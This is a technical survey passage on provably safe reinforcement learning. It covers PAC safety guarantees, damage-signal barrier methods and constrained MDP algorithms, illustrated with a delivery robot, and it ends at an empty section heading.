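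A robot needs to be safe only for its finite service life, which removes the logical obstacle to certifying it. The amount of testing required may still be a problem, however. A robot that takes one step per second for ten years takes about 315 million steps. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 5% of such robots would fall in that time, by this rule alone, takes 59 ten-year runs without a fall. A fast simulator could produce these runs in hours, but they would be useful only if it reproduced the slope. Learning a policy for a long horizon also takes many samples. Yang and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples for finite-horizon requirements grows with the third and fourth powers of $H$.

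### Knowing the smallest transition probability

Another option is to keep the "for ever" guarantee but assume that the agent knows a positive lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the probability of every possible transition. Enough clean samples can then prove that a transition is impossible, which the $3/n$ rule alone never does.

Take $p_{\min} = 0.01$. If bay A sloped, the robot would roll out of it with probability at least 1% per step, and it would survive 299 steps less than 5% of the time. So 299 safe steps show with 95% confidence that bay A doesn't slope at all, and that the robot can stay there for ever. Without $p_{\min}$, the same 299 steps would show only that the chance of rolling out is below about 1% per step. That is compatible with a certain fall. (The same assumption limits how long an unsafe action can escape detection by an agent with a damage signal.)

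A policy that passes through many states needs more evidence, because a mistake about any one of them could make the policy unsafe. If we add up the chances of a mistake across 14 squares, keeping the same overall confidence takes about 561 tries in each square, all without a safety violation.

Akshay and colleagues use $p_{\min}$ to recover a positive result for their certificates. Their method learns a model of the environment and computes how long the policy is expected to take to reach the target from each state. They prove that these expected times are a valid certificate for the real environment if the model's error is below an explicit threshold. The threshold is conservative, since certificates in their experiments often remained valid when the error was above it.

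The difficulty is that no experiment can establish $p_{\min}$, because any experiment could miss a rarer transition. The value has to come from knowledge of the machine or the building. If the engineer assumes 0.01 but bay A slopes with $p$ = one in 10,000, the robot passes the 299-step test 97% of the time and receives a certificate of permanent safety for a bay where it is certain to fall eventually.

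An agent can also guess $p_{\min}$. The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) works in stages and halves its guess at each one, so the guess eventually falls below the true value. With probability one, every policy it produces from some later stage onwards is optimal. But neither the agent nor its designers can tell when it has reached that stage, so the guarantee holds only in the limit and gives no stopping time.

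In 2021, Alur and colleagues listed as an open problem whether any algorithm converges to the best policy for every LTL requirement. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) credits Le and colleagues (2024) with an algorithm that does. It adds a simpler method for reaching a target, which stores one table of values instead of a model of the dynamics but needs an extra assumption about the environment. These results answer the open problem, but they don't contradict the impossibility result because none of them bounds the number of samples needed.

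Another compromise is to run the algorithm for a set time and have it return a policy with a bound on how far that policy is from the best. Yang and colleagues describe such a method by Ashok and colleagues (2019). In the worst case the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

### Knowing what cannot happen

Instead of knowing a lower limit on transition probabilities, the agent may know which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. Fu and Topcu (2014) gave a PAC algorithm for LTL requirements under this assumption. According to Yang and colleagues, its guarantee also depends on how long the environment takes to settle into a steady state.

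In the parking example, a list of possible transitions shows which bay leads to the stairs, so the robot needs no samples. The same reasoning works in any finite MDP. An algorithm can remove every action that could lead to an unsafe state, treat any state with no actions left as unsafe too, and repeat until nothing changes. From any state that remains, the agent can stay safe for ever with certainty. It needs samples only to estimate its chance of reaching those states from elsewhere. This method requires prior knowledge of which transitions are impossible, and no finite number of samples can provide that knowledge.

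Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, apply this division of labour to systems with continuous states. A random disturbance, such as a gust of wind, affects the system at each step. They assume the designer knows which disturbances are possible and exactly how the system responds to each, but not how likely each one is.

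A robust invariant set is a region that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Their central result is that the safe region contains such a set if and only if, from some starting state, the system has a positive chance of staying safe for ever. If there is such a set, a system that starts in it always stays safe. For the other direction, suppose that there is no such set. Then from every safe state, some finite sequence of possible disturbances drives the system out. Over a long enough period, the system therefore has at least some fixed positive chance of leaving, whichever safe state it starts from. Like the robot on the slope, it eventually leaves with probability one.

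The method first computes a robust invariant set from the known dynamics, without using data. It then uses a finite number of sampled disturbances to certify that, from certain starting states, the system reaches this set within a fixed time and stays safe on the way. If this certification succeeds, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the system stays safe for ever from those states with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Wu and colleagues describe this as the first PAC framework for infinite-time safety when the distribution of disturbances is unknown. The guarantee that the system stays safe after reaching the set depends entirely on prior knowledge, and a disturbance stronger than any the designer listed would void it. The method also certifies only a system whose behaviour is already fixed and does not learn a policy.

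### Knowing how long to watch

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, let the number of samples depend on how quickly an environment's long-run behaviour appears, which they measure by the $\varepsilon$-recurrence time $T$. Under a fixed policy, an agent in a finite MDP eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps revisiting every state in that set. For the robot in a sloping bay, the set is the stairs. The policy's $\varepsilon$-recurrence time is the shortest time in which, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the agent visits every state of one such set twice. The MDP's $\varepsilon$-recurrence time is the longest of these times over all policies that always choose the same action in the same state.

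Their algorithm, $\omega$-PAC, counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until it has tried an action $k$ times in a state, it assumes that taking the action there leads straight to success. It computes the best policy under these assumptions, follows it for $T$ steps, resets, and updates its counts. It stops when the policy can no longer reach an action tried fewer than $k$ times within $T$ steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy's chance of satisfying the requirement is within $6\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm's current policy is worse than $9\varepsilon$-optimal for at most on the order of $|S|^3 |A| T^3/\varepsilon^4$ steps, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions.

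This is consistent with the impossibility theorems because $T$ provides the missing information. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a slope of one in a million gives the robot a recurrence time of about three million steps. Anyone who supplies a value of $T$ is asserting that no slope takes more than $T$ steps to become apparent. The bound grows with the cube of $T$, so a slope a tenth as steep makes it about a thousand times larger.

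The experiment ran the algorithm on a small grid in which the agent had to keep visiting two squares and avoid a trap. The problem had 12 states, four actions and a recurrence time of 19 steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state, and the run took about 40 minutes. Every observed policy was optimal, although the theorem guarantees only a result within 30 percentage points of the best.

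Perez and colleagues show how to bound $T$ using $p_{\min}$ when $T$ is unknown, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of states. For this grid, where the smallest transition probability is 0.2, the bound is about 22 billion steps instead of 19 steps.

Like other PAC guarantees, this one doesn't limit harm during learning. $\omega$-PAC assumes that unfamiliar actions succeed, so it favors them and may enter the trap many times before it stops.

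## Finding every unsafe action from a damage signal

Perez and colleagues' agent knows from the start which requirement it must satisfy. Suppose instead that the robot knows neither the dynamics nor what counts as unsafe. It observes only a damage signal $D_t$, which equals 1 if its action at step $t$ caused harm and 0 otherwise. As in the two-door example, such a robot cannot avoid all harm. But if it survives its accidents, it can find every unsafe action in a finite expected number of trials.

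Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, proved this for a single choice that the agent makes repeatedly. With Min, they extended the result to MDPs in their 2021 paper on limited exposure. Their central idea is that finding out whether an action can cause harm is easier than estimating how good it is, because one accident can show that an action is harmful, while estimating its value takes many trials.

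### Discarding an action at the first damage

Suppose a robot has ten ways of gripping a parcel, and nothing carries over from one parcel to the next. This is a multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among $K$ actions in which action $a$ causes damage with a fixed but unknown probability $\mu_a$. For now, any chance of damage makes an action unsafe. The robot tries grips at random and permanently discards a grip the first time that grip drops a parcel. It never discards a safe grip, because a safe grip never drops a parcel.

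Exposure is the number of times the agent takes an unsafe action, whether or not harm follows. (The 2020 paper calls it "handicap".) An unsafe grip lasts $1/\mu_a$ trials on average before its first drop, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{exposure}] \le \sum_{a\ \text{unsafe}} \frac{1}{\mu_a}.$$

If three of the ten grips are unsafe, with damage chances of 50%, 10% and 1%, the expected exposure is at most $2 + 10 + 100 = 112$ trials. Most of this comes from the least dangerous grip, which takes longest to detect. However, the robot drops only three parcels, because it discards each unsafe grip after one drop. The number of accidents never exceeds the number of unsafe actions, whatever the damage probabilities.

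Exposure stops growing because the robot never retries a grip it has discarded. In an ordinary bandit problem, by contrast, regret grows without limit because an agent searching for the best action must occasionally retry actions that look slightly worse, in case its estimates are wrong.

The whole search takes longer than the exposure suggests, since the robot also spends trials on safe grips. Suppose $M$ of the $K$ actions are unsafe, each with a damage chance of at least $\mu_{\text{low}}$, and the robot picks uniformly among those it has not discarded. Castellano and colleagues show that the time $T$ until it has found all of them satisfies

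$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le \frac{1}{\mu_{\text{low}}} \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \frac{K-i}{M-i} = \frac{1}{\mu_{\text{low}}} \left( M + (K-M)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{M}\right) \right).$$

For the ten grips, the bound is about 1,583 trials. The robot can also choose non-uniformly. If every remaining action keeps at least a fraction $\lambda$ of its probability under uniform choice, the bound grows by a factor of $1/\lambda$. For example, the robot could spend nine trials in ten on whichever grip looks fastest and choose uniformly in the rest, and the bound would be ten times as large.

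The published theorem makes a small error by replacing the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/M$ with $\log(M+1)$, which is smaller, so the result is not a valid upper bound. Suppose there are two actions, one safe and one that causes damage half the time. The robot picks the harmful action on half its trials and sees damage on half of those, so it needs four trials on average. The published formula gives about 3.4, while the formula with the sum gives exactly 4. Using $1 + \log M$ in place of the sum is simpler and always gives a valid upper bound.

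### When some damage is acceptable

If the owner accepts an occasional dropped parcel, one drop isn't enough to show that an action is unsafe, so the robot needs a statistical test. The owner has to choose three numbers for it: a limit $\mu$ on the chance of damage, a slack $\varepsilon$, and a tolerated probability $\alpha$ of discarding an action whose chance of damage is at least $\varepsilon$ below $\mu$.

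Castellano and colleagues adapt Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test. The robot keeps a score for each action, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the action's record would be if its chance of causing damage were $\mu$ than if it were $\mu - \varepsilon$. The robot discards the action when the score reaches $\log(1/\alpha)$. Wald's test can also stop by accepting an action, but this version only rejects, so the robot keeps checking the remaining actions.

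With $\mu = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, each drop adds $\log(0.10/0.05) \approx 0.693$ to a grip's score, and each successful grip subtracts $\log(0.95/0.90) \approx 0.054$. The robot discards a grip when its score reaches $\log 20 \approx 3.0$, so five drops in a row are enough. About 13 successes cancel one drop. An unsafe grip's score rises on average, so it eventually reaches the threshold with probability one.

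In general, a drop adds $g = \log\frac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon}$ to the score, and a success subtracts $\ell = \log\frac{1-\mu+\varepsilon}{1-\mu}$. The score of an action exactly at the limit therefore rises on average by

$$r = \mu g - (1-\mu)\,\ell$$

per trial, a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The published bound on the expected number of trials for each unsafe action is $1 + \log(1/\alpha)/r$. Here $r$ is about 0.0207, so the bound is about 146 trials. This is slightly too low, because the proof treats the last trial as an average one. The last trial is always a drop, which adds 0.693 to the score instead of 0.0207. Allowing for this gives

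$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha) + g}{r} \approx 179,$$

and an action just above the limit can need more than 146 trials on average. The robot finds more dangerous actions sooner. A grip that drops one parcel in five lasts between 31 and 39 trials on average, which means six to eight drops.

The robot also discards some acceptable actions. If a grip's damage chance is 5% or less, the robot keeps it with probability at least 95%, but the theorem gives no such guarantee for grips between 5% and 10%. The score rises on average whenever the damage chance exceeds about 7.2%, so the robot will eventually discard a grip that drops 8% of parcels, even though this grip meets the 10% limit. A smaller slack lets the robot keep more acceptable grips but slows the test. With a slack of 2 percentage points, the robot is certain to discard acceptable grips only if their damage chance is above about 9%, but the bound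 rises from 179 trials to about 1,270.

The 2020 paper tested the method in 16 runs on 1,000 simulated actions, with damage chances spread evenly between 0 and 20% and a limit of 10%. Exposure levelled off once the agent had discarded the unsafe actions. With a slack of 5 points and $\alpha = 0.1$, unsafe actions took fewer trials to discard on average than the published bound of about 112, though a few took more. The 2021 paper used the same setting and number of runs but varied the slack and $\alpha$. Increasing either one reduced exposure, but the agent kept a smaller share of the safe actions.

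That share counts only actions whose damage chance is below the limit by at least the full slack. At a slack of 5 points, about 250 of the 1,000 actions have damage chances between 5% and 10%, so they are acceptable but aren't counted. The agent would discard all of the roughly 140 above 7.2% if it ran long enough.

### Harm that arrives later

In an MDP, an action may do no damage itself but lead to a state where damage is unavoidable. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, proposed adding the damage signal to the usual reward signal and learning from it separately. They use a barrier function $B^*(s,a)$ with only two values. It is 0 if, after taking action $a$ in state $s$, some policy avoids damage for ever with probability one. Otherwise it is $-\infty$. The function satisfies

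$$B^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log(1-D) + \max_{a'} B^*(s',a')\right],$$

where $D$ is the damage signal and $s'$ the next state. The first term is 0 without damage and $-\infty$ with it. The second is $-\infty$ if every action in the next state is unsafe. Even a tiny chance of either makes the whole expectation $-\infty$.

The agent begins with $B = 0$ everywhere. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, observing damage $d$ and arriving in $s'$, it makes the update

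$$B(s,a) \leftarrow B(s,a) + \log(1-d) + \max_{a'} B(s',a').$$

The agent thus marks a state-action pair as unsafe in two cases: when the pair causes damage, and when it leads to a state where the agent has already marked every action. It never marks a safe pair or removes a mark. The starting values matter because a function that equals $-\infty$ everywhere also satisfies the equation, and an agent that started with that function would treat every pair as unsafe forever.

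The theorem assumes the agent has a sampler, which lets it observe one transition from any state and action it chooses. At each step, the agent draws a state-action pair at random from those it has not marked.

In a small example of how the marks spread, a robot can be in a corridor or on a ramp, and in either place it can wait or go. Waiting in the corridor is safe. Going from the corridor takes the robot onto the ramp half the time and otherwise leaves it there in the corridor. On the ramp, both actions cause a fall half the time, and the robot ends up in the corridor whether or not it falls. Three of the four state-action pairs are therefore unsafe, including going from the corridor, which never causes a fall directly but can lead to the ramp, where both actions can.

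| What the robot marks | Unmarked pairs beforehand | Chance of the mark per sample | Expected samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two ramp actions | 4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| The other ramp action | 3 | 1/6 | 6 |
| Going from the corridor | 2 | 1/4 | 4 |

The robot needs 14 samples on average. The expected exposure, meaning the number of samples of unsafe pairs, is about nine, but the robot falls only twice. It has to mark the corridor action last, because it can identify the ramp as a trap only after marking both ramp actions.

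The lag $L$ measures how deep such chains go. The first layer contains the states where every action may cause damage. Each further layer contains the states where every action may either cause damage or lead to an earlier layer. $L$ is the number of layers, which is 1 in the example. If $\rho$ is the smallest transition probability, Castellano and colleagues prove that the expected time to find every unsafe pair is at most

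$$(L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log\left(|S||A|+1\right).$$

For the robot, the bound is $2 \times 4 / 0.5 \times \log 5 \approx 26$ samples, compared with the true average of 14. The proof treats each layer as a separate bandit problem, then adds one more for the unsafe actions in safe states. It contains the same mistake about the logarithm, but the bound still holds because the pairs are split among the layers.

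A second, more serious gap in the theorem is that $\rho$ bounds only the probabilities of moving between states, although the proof also requires it to bound the probability of damage. Suppose the ramp causes a fall once in a thousand tries instead of every other time. The robot still always ends up in the corridor, so the probabilities of moving between states are unchanged and the formula still gives 26 samples, but the true average is now about 5,000. The theorem holds if $\rho$ is also at most the smallest non-zero probability of damage.

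Castellano and colleagues argue that this search needs far fewer samples than learning a good policy. If we ignore constants and logarithms, learning a policy within $\eta$ of the best takes about $1/((1-\gamma)^3\eta^2)$ samples per pair, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 1$, on a scale where the best possible total is 100, this is a million samples per pair. Finding the unsafe pairs takes about $(L+1)/\rho$ samples per pair, where $\rho$ is the probability of the rarest transition. With $L = 9$, this is 1,000 if $\rho = 0.01$, but ten million if $\rho$ is one in a million, which is more than learning the policy takes.

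### A robot that never delivers

On the slippery floor, no policy that delivers a parcel is certain to avoid a fall, so the barrier method ends up forbidding delivery. In the four squares beside the stairs, every action may end in a slide onto the stairs, so these squares form the first layer. In the four squares north of these, every action may end in a slide into the first layer, so they form the second. The robot can act in 13 squares with four actions each, and 37 of these 52 square-action pairs are unsafe. It needs at most about 62,000 samples, on average, to learn that it can stay safe only if it never leaves the west end of the building.

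While it learns this, the robot falls at most 17 times, once for each pair that can cause a fall directly. As with the grips, this limit holds with certainty, and it doesn't depend on $\rho$ or $L$.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) relax the requirement by giving the agent a damage budget, the most damage it may ever suffer in one run. They compute the smallest budget that each state-action pair needs. The agent then has to remember how much damage it has already suffered. In one of their examples, going left earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. With a budget of five, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the average damage had to stay within five, the best policy without memory would go left with probability 5/6 each time, and it would suffer more than five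 units of damage in about a third of all runs.

A budget for falls doesn't help the delivery robot. A fall ends the delivery, so every policy stays within a budget of one, and no policy that delivers stays within a budget of zero.

The sequential test can handle a requirement in between if the robot treats each whole route as a single action. With a limit of 2 falls per 100 deliveries, a slack of 1 and $\alpha = 0.05$, the test discards the edge route after 171 to 210 deliveries on average, or about seven or eight falls, and keeps the wall route with probability at least 95%. This requires giving the robot a short list of routes in advance.

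### The unrecognised finishing time

The robot is certain to find every unsafe pair eventually, but it may not be able to tell when it has found them all. A long run without a new mark could mean that none remain, or that one of the remaining pairs causes damage very rarely. As with the parking bays, no number of samples can distinguish these cases unless the robot is given a positive lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities.

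If the robot knows $\rho$, it can set a deadline for the search. Castellano and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the robot has finished after $1 + \log(1/\delta)$ times the bound on the expected time. In the ramp example, it can be 95% confident that it has finished after 103 samples. The chance that the search takes more than ten times the bound is at most about one in 8,000, whereas Markov's inequality only guarantees at most one in ten. The robot doesn't need to know $L$ exactly, because there can't be more layers than states, so it can use the number of states as an upper bound.

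The paper on damage budgets gives a simpler stopping rule that doesn't involve $L$. Suppose every possible combination of next state and damage signal has a probability of at least $\rho$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the robot has seen every possible combination after sampling each pair

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\log\frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta}$$

times. It can work out the unsafe pairs from this record, because it needs to know only what can happen, not how often. For the ramp at 95% confidence, $N$ is 12, or 48 samples in total.

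If the robot follows this rule literally, it samples the two ramp actions 24 times and falls about 12 times, compared with two falls under the barrier method. If no damage is acceptable, the robot can instead stop sampling a pair as soon as that pair causes a fall. It then falls at most twice and can still tell when it has finished.

Without knowing anything about $\rho$, an owner can be sure that the delivery robot will fall at most 17 times, but can't tell when the last fall will happen.

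### Without a sampler

The sampler is the least realistic assumption because a real robot cannot jump from the ramp to the corridor between steps unless somebody carries it. A simulator can do this, but simulated falls are harmless, so there is little reason to limit them. The method also assumes that the robot survives every fall and that the damage signal registers each one immediately, with no false alarms, since a single false alarm would make the robot permanently discard a safe action.

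The limit on accidents also holds without a sampler. Suppose each episode starts in the same safe state and ends at the first fall, and the robot always takes an unmarked action if it has one. Every episode with a fall then adds at least one new mark, because either an unmarked action caused the fall or an unmarked action led the robot into a state where every action was already marked. So the delivery robot, starting from the mail room, falls on at most 37 deliveries.

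Finding every unsafe action can take far longer, however. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, study an agent that learns in episodes, observes a noisy cost at every step, and knows no safe policy. An action whose average cost exceeds the limit by $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ tries to rule out. If an action is unsafe only because it may lead to a doomed state, they divide the number of tries for that state by the probability of reaching it.

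With a margin of 0.1, the first number is 100. If the robot can reach the damaging action only through two transitions, each with a 1% probability, and each doomed state has only one action, the number rises to $100/(0.01 \times 0.01)$, or one million. A robot with a sampler could visit each state directly, so it would need about 100 tries for each of the three discoveries. Zuo and colleagues prove that, even in a simple family of tree-shaped environments, no reliable rule can eliminate an action in substantially fewer tries than their measure gives.

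If every action that directly breaks the limit exceeds it by at least some fixed margin, a learner can still keep the total violation growing only like a power of the logarithm of the number of episodes. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, 2023) had already given a bound that depends on such a margin, also without assuming that a safe action always exists.

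### The simulated robot

Castellano and colleagues tested the barrier method without a sampler. In their simulation, a robot moves at constant speed through a square room with an obstacle in the middle and receives a damage signal if it hits the obstacle or a wall. They divided its position and heading into 3,528 states and gave it eight actions, which makes 28,224 state-action pairs. The robot learned the barrier in two million episodes, each starting from a random state and ending at a collision or after 100 steps.

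The robot then learned to reach a goal using Q-learning, choosing only from actions it had not marked as unsafe. An ordinary Q-learning agent learned the same task without this barrier. At several points during training, each agent ran 100 test trajectories. The agent with the barrier reached the goal in all 100 every time. The ordinary agent reached it in only 49 after 20,000 episodes, and again in 49 after 50,000. When both succeeded, the agent with the barrier was usually faster, although it kept further from the obstacle.

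This comparison favours the barrier because it leaves out the two million training episodes that came first and the collisions in them. That is 40 times as many episodes as the ordinary agent had completed at the later of those two checkpoints. But the barrier doesn't depend on the goal, so the robot could reuse it for any other task in the same room.

The grid probably explains some of the robot's caution. A move may cause a collision from one corner of a grid cell but be harmless from the opposite corner, and the robot marks that move as unsafe for the whole cell after a single collision. A finer grid would reduce this effect but add state-action pairs to explore.

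In *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) avoid the grid by training a neural network on continuous states. They consider systems where each action has only one possible result. They prove that every solution of the barrier equation describes a region in which the agent can stay safe forever, except the false solution that marks everything as unsafe. To keep the network away from that solution, they give it examples of actions known to be safe, such as small movements of a pendulum near its balance point. In five simulated runs, the pendulum fell less often during training than with an earlier method. But the method requires some safety knowledge at the start and has no bound on the number of steps.

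## Repeated episodes with and without a known safe policy

Under the barrier method, the delivery robot can't make any deliveries because every route to the desk carries some risk of a fall. An owner who can tolerate an occasional accident could instead limit the average harm per delivery. This limit is also easier to verify. A slide too rare to observe hardly affects the average harm of a short delivery, so the robot can check the average from a finite number of samples without knowing the smallest transition probability. The first few deliveries are the hard part because the robot starts with no samples.

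### A limit on expected cost

A constrained MDP gives every action in every state a cost as well as a reward, and here both lie between 0 and 1. An episode has $H$ steps. If $V_r^{\pi}$ and $V_c^{\pi}$ are the expected total reward and cost of policy $\pi$ in one episode, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le \tau.$$

The agent knows the states, the actions and the limit $\tau$. It doesn't know the dynamics, the rewards or the costs, but it observes a noisy reward and a noisy cost after each step.

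Suppose a delivery lasts 14 steps, each step can cause up to 1 euro of damage, and the limit is an average of 10 euros per delivery. The robot already has a slow policy that causes 6 euros of damage on average, so this policy is strictly safe, with a slack of 4 euros.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved guarantees for both cases in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. When the agent knows a strictly safe policy and its cost $c_0$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy it runs in $K$ episodes satisfies the limit, and its regret grows no faster than about $\sqrt{K}$. When the agent knows only that a policy with cost $c_0$ exists, its regret has the same order, and its total violation stays below a constant however large $K$ becomes. Earlier algorithms with $\sqrt{K}$ regret allowed the total violation to grow like $\sqrt{K}$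 too.

### Tossing a coin between two policies

A robot with a known safe policy can try out a policy that may be unsafe, as long as it doesn't do so too often. Suppose it wants to test a faster policy. A delivery can't cost more than 14 euros, so 14 is an upper bound on the new policy's expected cost even before the first trial. The robot tosses a fair coin before each delivery and follows the safe policy on heads and the new one on tails. The expected cost is then at most

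$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 6 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 14 = 10.$$

In general, if $u$ is the upper bound on the new policy's cost and $u > \tau$, the robot must choose the safe policy with probability at least

$$\lambda = \frac{u-\tau}{u-c_0}.$$

Zuo and Stradi use this rule, which comes from an earlier algorithm called S-OPS. As the robot runs the new policy, its estimates improve and the upper bound falls. When the bound reaches 11 euros, $\lambda = (11-10)/(11-6) = 1/5$, so the robot needs the safe policy on one delivery in five. When the bound is 10 euros or less, the robot doesn't need the safe policy. But if the new policy really costs 12 euros, a valid upper bound never falls below 12, and the robot must keep using the safe policy at least a third of the time.

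The guarantee applies only to the average over the coin toss. If the new policy really costs 14 euros, half of the robot's deliveries follow a policy that is well over the limit. A second robot that alternates between the two policies would do the same damage on average. But if we count only the positive excess of each episode, as Müller and colleagues recommend, the second robot has a violation of 4 euros on every other delivery and the first has none, because the first robot's cost is averaged over the coin toss before the excess is calculated.

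### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

The robot also has to decide which new policies are worth trying. Liu, Zhou and colleagues solve this with an algorithm called OptPess-LP, which repeats the following steps in each episode:

1. Estimate the dynamics, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes.
2. Raise each cost estimate by a margin for error, so that the agent is pessimistic about cost.
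3. Raise each reward estimate by a larger margin, so that the agent is optimistic about reward.
4. Compute the cost of the known safe policy from the raised estimates. If it is at least halfway between $c_0$ and $\tau$, run the safe policy.
5. Otherwise, find all policies whose raised cost is within the limit, and run the one with the highest raised reward.

The margins depend on how often the agent has tried an action. After $N$ tries in a given state at a given step of the episode, let

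$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{16|S|^2|A|HK}{\delta}}.$$

The margin for cost is $(1+H|S|)\beta$. One $\beta$ covers the error in the measured cost. The rest covers errors in the dynamics, since each of the $|S|$ next-state probabilities may be wrong by $\beta$, and each error can change the remaining cost by up to $H$ times its size. With probability at least $1-\delta$, these margins are large enough everywhere and in every episode. When they are, any policy whose raised cost is within the limit also has a true cost within the limit, so the algorithm never violates its constraint.

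An agent that was pessimistic about both reward and cost might never leave the safe policy to learn about others, because every unfamiliar policy would appear to have low reward and high cost. Optimism about reward leads the agent to try unfamiliar policies as soon as it can do so safely.

The margin for reward has to be especially large because the agent may not be allowed to run the best policy at first. While that policy's cost is uncertain, its raised cost may exceed the limit. The agent can still run a mixture of the best policy and the safe one, as in the coin toss, but the mixture earns less. Liu, Zhou and colleagues make the margin large enough that the mixture's raised reward is at least the best policy's true reward. The agent picks the policy with the highest raised reward, so its loss in that episode is at most the error in that policy's estimate. Running the policy reduces this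 error roughly like $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the errors over $K$ episodes add up to order $\sqrt{K}$.

Up to constants and logarithms, the full bound on regret is

$$\frac{H^3}{\tau-c_0}\sqrt{|S|^3|A|K} + \frac{H^5|S|^3|A|}{\min\left(\tau-c_0,\ (\tau-c_0)^2\right)}.$$

For the delivery robot, with 18 squares, four actions and a slack of 4 euros, this exceeds the largest possible loss until about 370 million deliveries. The algorithm is also slow to start exploring, because step 4 requires the raised cost of the safe policy to fall below 8 euros, which means the margins along its route must add up to less than about 2 euros. If the route never varies, $K$ is a billion and $\delta$ is 5%, this takes about 114 million deliveries. S-OPS starts exploring on the first delivery, because it can use the coin toss with the trivial upper bound of 14 euros.

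### Why small slack slows learning

If the safe policy barely meets the limit, the robot can rarely experiment. The table shows how often the rule for $\lambda$ requires the robot to use the safe policy when the limit is 10 euros.

| Cost of the safe policy | Slack | New policy may cost 14 | New policy may cost 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 9 | 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 97.6% | 90.9% |

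With a slack of 0.1 euros, the robot can at first try the new policy on only one delivery in 41. If there is no slack, it can't try the policy until it has other evidence that the policy is safe.

The effect on regret follows from rearranging the rule. If $d = \tau - c_0$ is the slack and $e = u - \tau$ is the possible excess of the new policy, then

$$\lambda d = (1-\lambda)\, e.$$

The safe policy's slack, multiplied by how often the robot uses that policy, equals the new policy's possible excess, multiplied by how often the robot uses the new one. This weighted excess counts uncertainty only in proportion to how often the robot runs the new policy, and each run reduces that uncertainty. Zuo and Stradi show that the weighted excess adds up to at most about $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes, so the expected number of episodes given up to the safe policy is of order $\sqrt{K}/d$. The original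 analysis of S-OPS ignored how rarely the robot runs uncertain policies when slack is small, and its bound grew with $1/d^2$.

A robot whose safe policy costs 9.9 euros may be able to find another that costs only 6. Zuo and Stradi's new algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with more slack, using the coin toss to stay within the limit. It computes a pessimistic estimate of the most promising candidate's slack and an optimistic estimate of $\rho$, the largest slack any policy can achieve. The search ends when the candidate's estimate is at least half the estimate of $\rho$, or when the original policy already meets this standard. The algorithm then uses the policy it has found as its new safe policy.

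If we keep only the dependence on slack and the number of episodes, its regret is at most about

$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{d\rho}.$$

For $d$ below 1, the corresponding bound for OptPess-LP is $\sqrt{K}/d + 1/d^2$. With $d = 0.1$ and $\rho = 4$, both terms of the new bound are 40 times smaller. Zuo and Stradi's guarantee also holds when the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, as long as the costs come from a fixed distribution.

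They also prove that no algorithm that stays safe in every episode can improve on this dependence, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof uses single-step episodes with three actions, one of them known to be safe. The other two earn more reward, but only one of them has the large slack $\rho$, and the agent doesn't know which. To be safe in both cases, it can give these two actions a combined probability of only about $d/\rho$. Each try provides information of order $\rho^2$, so an episode provides about $d\rho$ on average. The agent therefore needs on the order of $1/(d\rho)$ episodes to tell the cases apart, and it loses reward throughout.

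### Measuring the slack

These methods need to know the cost of the safe policy, or at least an upper limit on it. An engineer may be confident that a slow, cautious policy is strictly safe without knowing by how much. Li and colleagues let the agent measure the slack by running the safe policy repeatedly. After $t$ episodes, for a single constraint, the error in the average cost is at most

$$w = H\sqrt{\frac{\log(4K/\delta)}{2t}}$$

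with high probability. The agent stops when the measured slack is at least $3w$, then subtracts $w$ from it to be cautious. The true slack is at most the measured slack plus $w$, so the cautious figure is at least half the true slack.

This phase causes no violations because the agent runs only the safe policy. With a slack of 4 euros, $\delta$ at 5% and a billion planned deliveries, the phase takes at most about 2,500 deliveries. With a slack of 1 euro, it takes up to about 39,000. However, the agent still relies on the engineer's judgement that the policy is strictly safe. If the policy exceeds the limit, the measured slack is unlikely ever to reach $3w$, and the agent keeps running an unsafe policy.

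### When the agent knows no safe policy

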